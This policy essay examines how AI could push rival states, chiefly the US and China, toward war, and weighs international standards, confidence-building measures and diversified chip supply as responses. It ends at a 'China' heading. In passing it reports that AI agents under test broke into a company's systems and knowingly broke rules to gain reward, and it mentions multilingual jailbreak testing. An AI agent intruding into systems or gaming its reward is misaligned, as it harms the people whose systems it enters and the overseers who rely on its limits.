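# International Standards, Confidence-Building Measures and Diversified Chip Supply as Responses to AI-Driven Escalation

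## How AI could push rival states toward conflict

AI-driven escalation occurs when the use, failure or expected future power of AI systems causes or speeds up a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict between states. Discussion centers on the United States and China, which lead the world in AI, both have nuclear weapons, and are at odds over Taiwan, whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Researchers and officials have proposed responses that include international standards, confidence-building measures and a more diversified chip supply. International standards are published technical specifications or procedures agreed in an international body, and are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Confidence-building measures are steps short of arms limitation, such as notifications or hotlines, that make a state's conduct easier for its rivals to understand.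 Diversification means spreading a production step across more countries or firms so that losing one does not stop supply. Whether these responses would lower the risk of war depends on how such a war might start.

### Forms of escalation

Researchers classify escalation by intent. Escalation is deliberate when a government means to raise the stakes, for example by bombing a new class of targets to force a concession. It is inadvertent when a government acts intentionally but does not realize that the other side will see the act as escalation, for example when it uses conventional weapons to strike a radar station that the enemy also relies on to warn of nuclear attack. Escalation is accidental when nobody ordered the act, as when a faulty system fires a missile.

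*AI and International Security*, Puscas's 2023 taxonomy of risks for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, includes accidents, intended escalation and inadvertent escalation among the ways AI may raise the risk of armed conflict. She adds that these risks increase one another. A system that copes badly with unfamiliar conditions can malfunction, and the malfunction can lead a rival to miscalculate. Distinguishing accidents from intended escalation matters in practice because a phone call may clear up an accident but will not stop a government that wants to fight.

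### Four pathways

AI could escalate a crisis by speeding up decisions. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania and the think tank RAND, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes of a "flash war". The name comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped cause American share prices to plunge and rebound within the hour. A military version might begin when a patrol drone strays toward a warship. The ship's automated defenses fire, the drone's command system marks the ship as hostile and launches an attack on it, and several vessels are on fire before either head of government has heard of the drone. Brundage warns that hotlines may prove too slow for such a crisis unless governments prepare them in advance. When he wrote, he saw no public evidence that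 much of that work had begun.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that competition would speed up the automation of warfare and could tempt a nuclear power to hand launch decisions to machines. Several governments have given assurances that they will not do this, but the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent, and a weaker state that is losing ground might find such automation attractive. Human operators could also rely too heavily on a machine's advice in a crisis, and researchers have begun to study this concern in war games with language models.

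A crisis of this kind can also start with a regional war. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) describe four steps by which such a war could grow into a larger one: war breaks out, great powers back opposite sides, the fighting pushes them to do more, and attempts to de-escalate fail. By their count, no Cold War proxy war went through all four. They credit direct communication between the superpowers, hours to decide, somewhat loose ties between patrons and clients, and mutual recognition of nuclear red lines. AI could shorten the time to decide and tighten those ties. Kempkey and colleagues judge it "somewhat likely" that this route raises the risk of great-power war but don't put a number on it, which seems right because there is no past case to base one on.

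AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, can also harm another country without any government ordering it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on the incident as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, the signal that training teaches them to maximize. Both companies were American and could resolve the matter between themselves. If the agents had broken into a Chinese port operator instead, Chinese officials would have had to judge whether the cause was a malfunction or an intelligence operation disguised as one. They could have learned little from an American denial, because the US government would deny involvement in either case.

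Fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead could also push states toward conflict. Much of the literature on this concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence, which would far exceed that level. If AI systems help to build successively better AI systems, superintelligence could follow soon after AGI, and a government that saw a rival about to reach it might strike first. Brundage calls this preemptive war, but the more exact term is preventive attack, an attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later.

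A Chinese or Russian planner could reasonably read some American statements about AI as threats. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also cites an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who hoped that a coalition of democracies would use AI to reach "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

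The last pathway is the chip supply chain. American firms such as Nvidia design most advanced AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea make them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds machines that the chipmakers need. Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own, is a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain held by so few producers that its loss stops the whole chain. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would have endangered trade and an American partner even twenty years ago, but now it would also cut American AI companies off from their main supplier. If officials in Washington believed that AI would settle the future balance of power, they would have a further reason to fight early. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war, although some analysts hold that the island's chips protect it, a claim known as the silicon shield.

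### Why rational states fight

These pathways explain how a crisis might begin or worsen, but not why two governments that both stand to lose by fighting would fail to settle. The standard answer comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. His argument starts from the observation that war destroys things of value, so some peaceful division of the stakes should always leave both sides better off than fighting.

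He illustrates the point with two parties who must divide $100. Either can instead start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. Fighting is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and war would inflict losses of c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> on the two sides, measured as shares of the prize. If neither side likes or dislikes gambling for its own sake, both do better than war with any division in the bargaining range, where A's share is more than p − c<sub>A</sub> and less than p + c<sub>B</sub>.

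Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments might miss it. (He allows for a third, a prize that nobody can divide, but thinks it less convincing, and Powell (2006) argued that such cases are really commitment problems.)

The first reason is private information. If both parties in the $100 example feel certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them. They could in principle correct the error by sharing what they know, but each gains in bargaining by seeming stronger than it is, so neither believes the other. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders underrated the Japanese army. Japan could not correct them by announcing how good its forces were, since the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

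AI probably makes it even harder for rival states to judge each other's strength. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A government may also lose a capability by demonstrating it. For example, a secret way into an enemy's network works only until the enemy learns of it.

A commitment problem arises when a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to exploit its strength later, because no court has the power to enforce such a promise between states. This can lead to war even between states that know everything about each other. Fearon also treats war over strategic territory as a kind of commitment problem, and the idea applies to Taiwan's chip plants today because whoever controls them may bargain from greater strength afterward.

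Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but cannot trust each other not to shoot first. If attacking first raises a state's chance of victory by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, then under any peaceful division at least one state would do better by attacking. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages this large have caused many wars. Smaller ones still narrow the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and fast automated weapons or cyberattacks could have that effect.

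### A worked example

Fearon's model of preventive war runs over an endless series of periods. A version with two periods keeps the arithmetic short. Each period brings a prize worth 1. A war in the first period settles who gets both prizes, and it costs each side 0.1. One state is in decline. It would win today with probability 0.6, so it expects the following from war now:

2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1

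Under peace, the rising state can give the declining state the entire first-period prize, worth 1. In the second period it will concede only enough to keep the declining state from fighting, which is that state's new chance of winning minus the cost of war. If the chance has fallen to 0.3, the concession is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Peace can therefore give the declining state up to 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, which is more than the 1.1 it expects from war, so a deal is possible.

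If the chance falls to 0.1, the concession is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. Peace then gives the declining state at most 1.0, so it does better to attack at once. The rising state would rather avoid war, from which it expects only 2 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.7. If it gave the other side 0.15 of the second prize and kept 0.85, both would be better off than if they fought. But the rising state will have no reason to keep that promise once the second period arrives, and both governments know this from the start, so no promise can prevent the attack.

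Nobody in the example has misjudged anything, so a hotline would not help. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, not an invasion. He interprets the 1991 war over Kuwait in the same way, since Iraq was never going to invade the United States but would have gained great bargaining leverage from controlling the Gulf's oil.

The outcome depends on how far the declining state expects its chances to fall and on the cost of war. Much of the argument over AI and war is about these two quantities. With the numbers above, a deal is possible as long as the later chance is at least 0.2. If war cost each side more than 0.2 instead of 0.1, the declining state would prefer peace however far its chances fell.

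### The dispute over an AI race

Advocates of an American race to superintelligence assume that the technology would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and argue that China or Russia would then regard an American project as a threat to its survival. Either state might judge that a limited cyber or conventional attack on data centers or chip plants carried less risk than waiting.

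Katzke and Futerman argue that Washington could escape this danger only if its rivals failed to grasp what was at stake, if it managed to hide a vast project, or if the rivals thought they could win, which implies a race too close to leave time for safety. Spying would not solve the problem, because rivals who could steal the work would erase the lead, and being unable to steal it would give them more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which players who fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. That evidence is suggestive at best, because players in a game do not risk their own cities.

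Rendall and colleagues give a similar warning more tentatively. They acknowledge that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that a strike might fail to destroy the rival's program, and that it is hard to picture either nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI systems improving at runaway speed.

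In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, Fearon himself argues that AI is unlikely to end each side's ability to destroy the other's cities, the central fact of the nuclear age. If AI could break into nuclear command systems, a state would cut them off from outside networks. If AI made missile defense nearly perfect, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into enemy territory ahead of time, much as traffickers move drugs. A general could choose a line of attack by tossing coins in private, and no machine could predict the plan before the order went out. A first strike on a whole arsenal would also require an enormous number of details to go right, and nobody can test it beforehand. In the terms of the two-period example, Fearon holds that the drop in strength would be smaller than advocates of racing imagine, and that war would remain ruinous.

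Fearon's argument about capabilities is strong, and it gives good reason to think that a preventive war over AI would be a mistake. It gives less reason to think that no government will start one, because a leader who expects the country's chances to fall to 0.1 will act on that estimate even if it is wrong. Rendall and colleagues argue that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Fearon also grants that an arms race to restore secure deterrents would bring its own dangers. LawAI, a research institute, similarly concludes that if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and that if it does not survive, international security is in grave danger whoever wins.

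Other critics reject the label "arms race" altogether. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, considers the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues find some support for this. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, China does not publicly talk or act as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. Public conduct is imperfect evidence of what governments do in private, but it suggests that a race is not yet a settled fact. China may still feel compelled to join one if the American story becomes widely accepted.

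Katzke and Futerman see the situation as closer to a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They give each state 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state then does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. The figures are only illustrative, though, and the result depends on the low value of racing alone. If that value were above 10, as an enthusiast for superintelligence might well believe, each side would do better to race whatever the other did. Sarah Kreps, in the Perry World House volume, goes further than the other skeptics and argues that developing AGI faster could improve strategic stability.

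Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also worry about an all-out race and propose to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Diversified chip supply fits this approach because it leaves an attacker with less to gain from any one target. The fear of a decisive lead is the hardest of the four pathways to address, because information alone does not solve a commitment problem. Brundage would add verification to shared safety and security standards, so that states could check, by technical or other means, whether a rival keeps its commitments. Without such checks, none of the responses does much to reduce that fear.

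| Response | Pathways it mainly addresses | How it is meant to help |
|---|---|---|
| International AI standards | Harm across a border; fear of a decisive lead, if verification comes with them | Common tests and controls make failures rarer and give rivals a shared baseline to check |
| Confidence-building measures | Machine-speed decisions; harm across a border | Notifications and hotlines help a rival tell an accident from an attack before it responds |
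| Diversified chip supply | Dependence on chips from a contested place | Other sources of supply lower the stakes of a crisis over Taiwan |

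## How international AI standards are made and what they could prevent

Governments and companies often agree that AI needs international standards without agreeing on what a standard is. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) finds this vagueness even in work on frontier AI, the most capable current models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* applies the word to any useful agreement, from common definitions to detailed technical specifications. These differences matter for the risk of war because a rival gives up almost nothing by accepting common definitions but could lose a military or commercial advantage by accepting limits on what its models may do.

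### Four kinds of standard

A vocabulary standard defines terms, as ISO/IEC 22989 does for basic AI concepts. A management process standard describes how an organization should work, including who is responsible for an AI system and how staff assess its risks. A test method standard specifies how to measure a property, so that two laboratories testing the same model get the same result. A performance threshold is a score or failure rate that a system must meet. It might require a model to refuse 999 of every 1,000 requests for help breaking into a power grid.

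To apply that threshold, testers would need a test method that specifies the 1,000 requests and how to score the answers, and they would need to agree on what counts as a refusal. International work on AI has so far produced mainly vocabulary, management standards and some test methods. Companies still largely set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, developers promised to define for themselves the level of risk they would not accept. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) suggest in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that governments could help work out shared thresholds and decide what should happen when a model crosses one.

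### From proposal to publication

The main international body for AI standards is SC 42. It belongs to JTC 1, a joint committee for information technology that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up in 1987. JTC 1 has issued about 3,000 standards, including one for the JPEG image format. JTC 1's members are national standards organizations, and those of the United States and China both vote in SC 42.

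A standard starts with a proposal, usually from one of these national bodies. If the subcommittee votes to take it up and enough members promise to send experts, a working group writes a draft and revises it until the members broadly agree. The text then goes out as a Draft International Standard for a twelve-week ballot. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against, not counting abstentions. For example, if 30 participating members and 6 other countries vote, the draft needs at least 20 of the 30 in favor and no more than 9 of the 36 against. If the text still needs technical changes, the members vote again on a final draft under the same rule. The process usually takes about three years.

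Each country has one vote, so neither the United States nor China can veto a standard, and either can be outvoted. Governments can accept this because they are free to ignore the standard.

ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI inside an organization, went through these steps. A notice on the AI Standards Hub, a British website, gave readers until January 2, 2023 to comment on the draft. ISO/IEC published the standard as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) on December 18 of that year, so the last part of the process alone took almost twelve months.

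The standard runs to 51 pages and applies to any organization that provides or uses AI, whatever its size. Under it, a company writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records and audits itself. It can also pay an outside auditor to certify this. A hospital that buys a chatbot and a laboratory that trains frontier models can hold the same certificate. Several countries have since adopted the text as a national standard. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted it without changes, Australia adopted it in the same year, and SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards body, published the European edition in May 2026.

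### How a voluntary standard gains force

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes how laws, contracts and customers can make a voluntary standard hard to avoid. Legislators can write a standard into regulation, as Brazil, China, India and South Korea have done in various fields. Governments can also require contractors to follow one. At the US Department of Defense, a project manager who wants a software engineering standard followed cites it in the request for proposals, the department writes it into the contract, and officials later judge the work against it. Large companies make similar demands of their suppliers. A firm that follows a recognized standard may also pay less for insurance and have a better defense if someone sues it.

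Trade law puts some pressure on governments to adopt international standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members that regulate a product to use international standards where these exist and are effective and appropriate. When a new standard appears, one member can challenge another's older laws. But Cihon cites WTO figures from 2015 that show about 25,000 notices of national measures, 473 concerns from other members and only 6 disputes. The agreement covers products and the processes tied to them, so it does not apply to basic AI research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers software that has no physical form. It also lets governments depart from a standard for urgent reasons of national security, which the United States or China would probably cite if it refused a standard that constrained its most capable models.

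Firms sometimes adopt costly standards that no law requires. By 2017, firms in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates for ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, although getting certified could cost more than $100,000 per facility. They wanted regulators to think well of them. Cihon concedes that the standard has not solved the larger environmental problems, and he expects AI standards to be a partial solution too. Businesses have their own reason to want international AI standards. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) warns that countries' AI laws, and even their standards, are diverging.

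### Coordination without a treaty

Cihon argues more broadly that standards could help rivals coordinate on AI without a treaty. The institutions already exist, and their engineers argue on technical grounds and can settle on a text without unanimity. A developer that publicly commits to a standard reveals something about its practices without publishing its research. Modest agreements can also lead to stronger ones. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer gave governments a framework for the later Montreal Protocol, which they did enforce.

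Whether a standard needs enforcement depends on what each party gains by complying. A phone maker has no reason to abandon the common network protocol, because its phones would stop connecting. Cihon calls such self-sustaining rules network standards. A pollution limit is different, because each factory does best if the others comply while it cheats. Cihon calls rules like this enforced standards, since they need an institution that rewards compliance or punishes cheating.

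Definitions and test methods are mostly network standards. A rule that makes developers hold back a dangerous model would be an enforced standard, and no regulator has authority over both the United States and China. Cihon thinks markets can partly make up for the lack of a regulator. A multinational firm that must meet a standard in one large market often finds it cheaper to meet it everywhere, and then lobbies for its competitors to face the same rule, as DuPont did over ozone-depleting chemicals. But this works only for firms that sell on both sides of the rivalry, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. Cihon also expects safety standards for basic research to be especially hard to establish, because that work is so far from any commercial product.

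Standards could even speed up an AI race, because common tools and processes make AI cheaper to deploy, which draws more money into research. Cihon argues that safety standards and greater trust between developers could offset this. But the safety standards he proposes need enforcement, so the race might well speed up before those standards take effect.

### Agreeing on what counts as an incident

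If an AI agent from one country damages a port in another, both governments will need to work out quickly what happened. A common definition of an AI incident could help, since each government would already know which events the other records and which facts it normally shares. Bucknall and colleagues consider such a definition a suitable subject for cooperation between rivals. They point out that existing incident databases rely on news articles and so miss events that never become public. A useful standard would also have to specify how serious an event must be to require a report, and who should receive it.

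SC 42 has been working on a related standard for AI system logging, which ISO listed as a final draft. Logs in a common format would help investigators trace what an agent did, if its owner handed them over.

Nobody has yet relied on such a definition in a crisis between rivals, so we can only infer its effect on escalation. Many of the institutions and procedures needed to apply it are also missing. In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI models with advanced hacking skills and to keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters story. Even with a registry, a shared definition would help mainly with genuine accidents, because a government that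 had used an AI agent for sabotage could file a correctly completed report that described the attack as a malfunction.

### Test results that both sides can read

Rivals might also misjudge each other less if they could interpret each other's AI tests. A Chinese official who hears that an American model scored 90% on a test of hacking skill would want to know what a Chinese team would have found with the same model. The closest evidence comes from a network of government institutes that test AI, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026),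 from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists ten members, which do not include China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In the first joint test by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B through public benchmarks. The model's scores on a set of school math problems initially differed by more than 5 percentage points between teams, according to the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The teams compared code and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and had extracted its answers in different ways. After they corrected this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.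 On a reading test for which the teams had deliberately written different prompts, the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7.

The governments were friendly, their experts met every week, and they were using an open model and easy tests. Two rivals who refused to show each other their code might have taken the same gap for deception. The exercise supports the case for standard test methods, but suggests that a written method is not enough unless the parties can compare their work.

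*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a second exercise, led by Singapore. It tested two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili. The institutes helped translate more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, though within about 10 to 15% of the English results, and jailbreaks exposed the largest weaknesses. Another AI model graded the answers, but subtle cases still needed human oversight. Most languages had few human reviewers, and the reported results come from a single run. Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages* concludes that testers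 should standardize their scoring criteria in advance.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls Kenya's role in the work "extractive collaboration" because Kenyan experts annotated and analyzed the Kiswahili answers while Singapore built the tools and led the overall analysis. Results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points between the two models. Governments that have little say in how a test works may be slow to trust its results.

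The third exercise, in July 2025, moved from testing conversations to testing AI agents. It used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 software tools in nine languages to test whether two models would leak sensitive information or assist fraud. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the better model behaved safely in at most 57% of cases in any language and the other in at most 35%. Even in the best combinations of model and type of risk, the models behaved safely in only 60 to 70% of cases, compared with about 99% in the earlier exercise, which used different models and tasks. The two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases and were usually too lenient.

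A separate strand measured the agents' hacking skill. The agents ran into bugs in the test machines on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have understated their ability. A rival that relied on understated scores would underrate the system, which is the kind of mistake about strength that Fearon thinks can lead to war. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), emphasizes that the work was meant primarily to improve testing methods and only secondarily to produce results.

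The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise. The joint tests are good evidence that partners can make their results comparable with effort, but American and Chinese teams have not tried this together through this network.

### Safety work in a race

Developers who fear falling behind may cut back on testing. A common standard could relieve this pressure if it placed the same burden on all serious competitors, but there is little direct evidence that it would. Cihon notes that countries seldom race to the bottom in regulation, because policies and investments change slowly. He suspects that AI will be an exception because so much is at stake. The success of ISO 14001 shows that firms will pay for a good reputation, but accepting a delay that might lose them the lead is harder.

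The trust dilemma described by Katzke and Futerman helps show when a standard could make a difference. Suppose racing while the rival holds back is worth 9 points instead of their 2, with the other payoffs unchanged, and let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10q and racing is worth 9q + (1 − q), so holding back is the better choice only if q is above one half. Readable test results under a common standard might raise a government's estimate of q from 0.4 to 0.6 and so change its decision. Only a penalty, not test results, could sway a government that prefers to race whatever its rival does.

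Standards are most useful to governments that would prefer not to race but don't trust their rival. Penalties are harder to arrange. For example, the White House accord that six American companies signed in September 2026 relies on voluntary safety measures and has no formal enforcement mechanism.

### What rivals could standardize together

Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers in working with a rival on AI safety: the work may advance AI capabilities generally, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. They assess four fields of research against these dangers and judge that protocols and verification methods are easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. The table summarizes their reasoning. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

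| Field | Work that rivals could more safely share | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Incident definitions, safety frameworks, general rules for protecting model weights | Too much detail could reveal security practices; states may bend the text to their own advantage |
| Verification methods | Ways to confirm facts that both sides already know, such as the computing power used in training | Inspectors could learn about chips or data center security; a hidden flaw could let a party fake compliance |
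| Infrastructure | General software for running tests | A partner could use shared computers to build harmful systems |
| Evaluations | Tests for bias, false statements or performance in many languages | Techniques for bringing out a model's full hacking or weapons skills could help a rival improve its own models |

Standards are mostly protocols that record what all parties already know, so they carry less risk than evaluations. Evaluators trying to find the limits of a model's abilities look for prompts that improve its performance, and developers can copy those prompts. The instruction to "think step by step", for example, raised scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their products. A good test of a dangerous skill also lets anyone who wants a model with that skill measure their progress.

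A test of AI models may work only if its questions stay secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Scale withholds the data because models can learn a widely distributed test. If the US government gave the questions to Beijing, it would risk spoiling the test and reveal something about which chemical risks concern it.

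A standard could avoid part of this problem by specifying how testers work and report their results while keeping the test questions secret. Canada's institute has similarly recommended that other evaluators disclose a test's purpose and method but not sensitive data. The Open Skies Treaty is a precedent. It let countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a set resolution. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early experiments with testing environments that keep the test data private. They rank the four fields using argument and historical analogy, because governments have too little experience of such cooperation to measure what information leaks.

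### Military systems, slow drafting and certificates

Civilian standards are least likely to reach the AI systems closest to a war, because civilian rules usually exclude military systems. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems that serve only military, defense or national security purposes. ISO/IEC 42001 is broad enough for a defense ministry to adopt, but no customer or trade rule would require it to. This gap grows as armed forces adopt commercial models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes partnerships between defense contractors and AI companies to build military applications on frontier models. A civilian test may expose flaws in the underlying model, but it will not show how the model behaves once an army connects it to drones and radar. Addressing that behavior depends on separate military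 commitments.

Drafting is also slow compared with AI development, where leading developers now release new models every few months. Comments on the ISO/IEC 42001 draft were due about a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the drafters had done most of their work before chatbots reached a mass market. In June 2026, two and a half years after the standard came out, ISO still listed guidance on implementing it as a new project.

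Supporters of standards can reply that a management process goes out of date slowly because it does not depend on any particular model. For newer subjects, ISO and IEC can issue a technical specification, which skips the later ballots. Cihon suggests that researchers first write some standards themselves and later hand them to an international body. The institutes' network has done something similar. UK AISI reports that in July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guidance, which covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and bring out a model's full ability. The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American guideline.

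Even so, the guidance came 20 months after the first joint test, which is faster than ISO's usual three years but still slow compared with the pace of model development. Chinese experts were also not part of the network that wrote it, so it lacks SC 42's main advantage for easing a rivalry. A small group of partners can move quickly, but it would then have to persuade Beijing to accept a text it had no part in writing.

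A certified process does not prove that a model is safe. An auditor can confirm that a company assesses its risks without knowing whether the assessment is right, and a company could complete every step and still release a model that breaks out of its test environment. Arms inspectors have had an easier task. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the INF Treaty measured neutrons to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can show in advance what an AI model will do, and research on the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

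Process standards can still make accidents rarer by requiring organizations to look for faults. Car makers and nuclear regulators use functional safety standards, under which engineers assess each risk and reduce it to a tolerable level. That approach works only if engineers can measure the risk. In the 2025 exercise on agents, AI judges and human reviewers disagreed in roughly a quarter of cases about whether an agent had behaved safely, too often to support a strict limit on failures.

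## Why the United States, China and the European Union back different standards

Even if engineers agreed on how to test an AI agent, governments would still compete over whose test became the international standard. American, Chinese and European officials all support international AI standards in some form. They disagree about who should write them and where, because the choice affects which companies profit and whose idea of a safe system other countries adopt. This disagreement could affect the risk of war if Washington and Beijing each end up using tests whose results the other cannot interpret or does not believe.

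### What a power gains from its own standard

A company whose national specification becomes the international standard can keep its designs, test records and trained staff, while foreign competitors have to change theirs. Its engineers also know the text early because they helped write it.

Some standards also earn royalties for patent holders, because a manufacturer often cannot follow a technical standard without using someone's patent. In 2021 the Chinese company Huawei announced that it would charge phone makers up to $2.50 for each 5G phone, so a company that sold 100 million could owe $250 million. Royalties matter little for the AI standards finished so far, because nobody needs a patent license to use a definition or keep records of risks. They could matter more for standards on robots and on the protocols that AI agents use to identify themselves.

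A standard can also open or close a market. In 2003 China ordered that wireless devices sold there use its own encryption standard, WAPI, which foreign companies could obtain only by working with Chinese ones. The US government objected, and China suspended the order the next year. In 2006 the national members of ISO and the IEC chose a competing design from the IEEE, a US-based engineering association. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Philippe Metzger, the IEC's secretary-general, says international standards give a company credibility and access to markets, and make it more "bankable".

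The last gain is that a government whose preferred text is already the international standard can use World Trade Organization rules to object when a rival writes different requirements into law.

These gains explain why governments can fail to agree even on a standard that nobody would want to break afterward. To use invented numbers, suppose the United States and China each value worldwide use of their own standard at 10, worldwide use of the rival's at 7, and a divided world at 4. Both would rather accept the rival's standard than divide the world, but each does better by holding out if it thinks the other is more likely than not to give in. If enough friendly countries adopt one side's standard to make a divided world worth 8 to that side, it has no reason to accept the rival's standard. Both governments therefore have an interest in persuading other countries to adopt their standards.

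### The United States

The United States leaves most standards work to industry. The American National Standards Institute, a private organization, represents the country in ISO and runs the secretariat of SC 42. Company engineers do much of the drafting, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, contributes research and guidelines. This arrangement suits a country whose companies lead the field. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 from Chinese institutions and 13 from the rest of the world, according to UN scientific panel figures reported in The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

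In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned NIST's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The administration has since renamed the center to fit its preferred term, super intelligence. The center was to test models for security risks, resist foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome, and help secure American dominance of international AI standards. That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluation measured the models' hacking skill, their resistance to jailbreaks, and how often they repeated what the center called inaccurate narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. Chinese rules from 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese company could do badly on part of an American test by obeying Chinese law.

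In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House proposed exporting American chips, models, software and standards as a package to countries willing to join an American AI alliance. It also wanted to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology.

President Trump stated the American position most bluntly on November 19, 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, chaired by Xi Jinping. Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". He called the technology "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management.

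Taken literally, this rules out giving an international body the power to make American companies comply with international standards, but allows the standards themselves, which those companies help to write. Other governments can still write a standard into their own laws, so an administration that wants no foreign control over its companies also has reason to watch who drafts the standards.

### China

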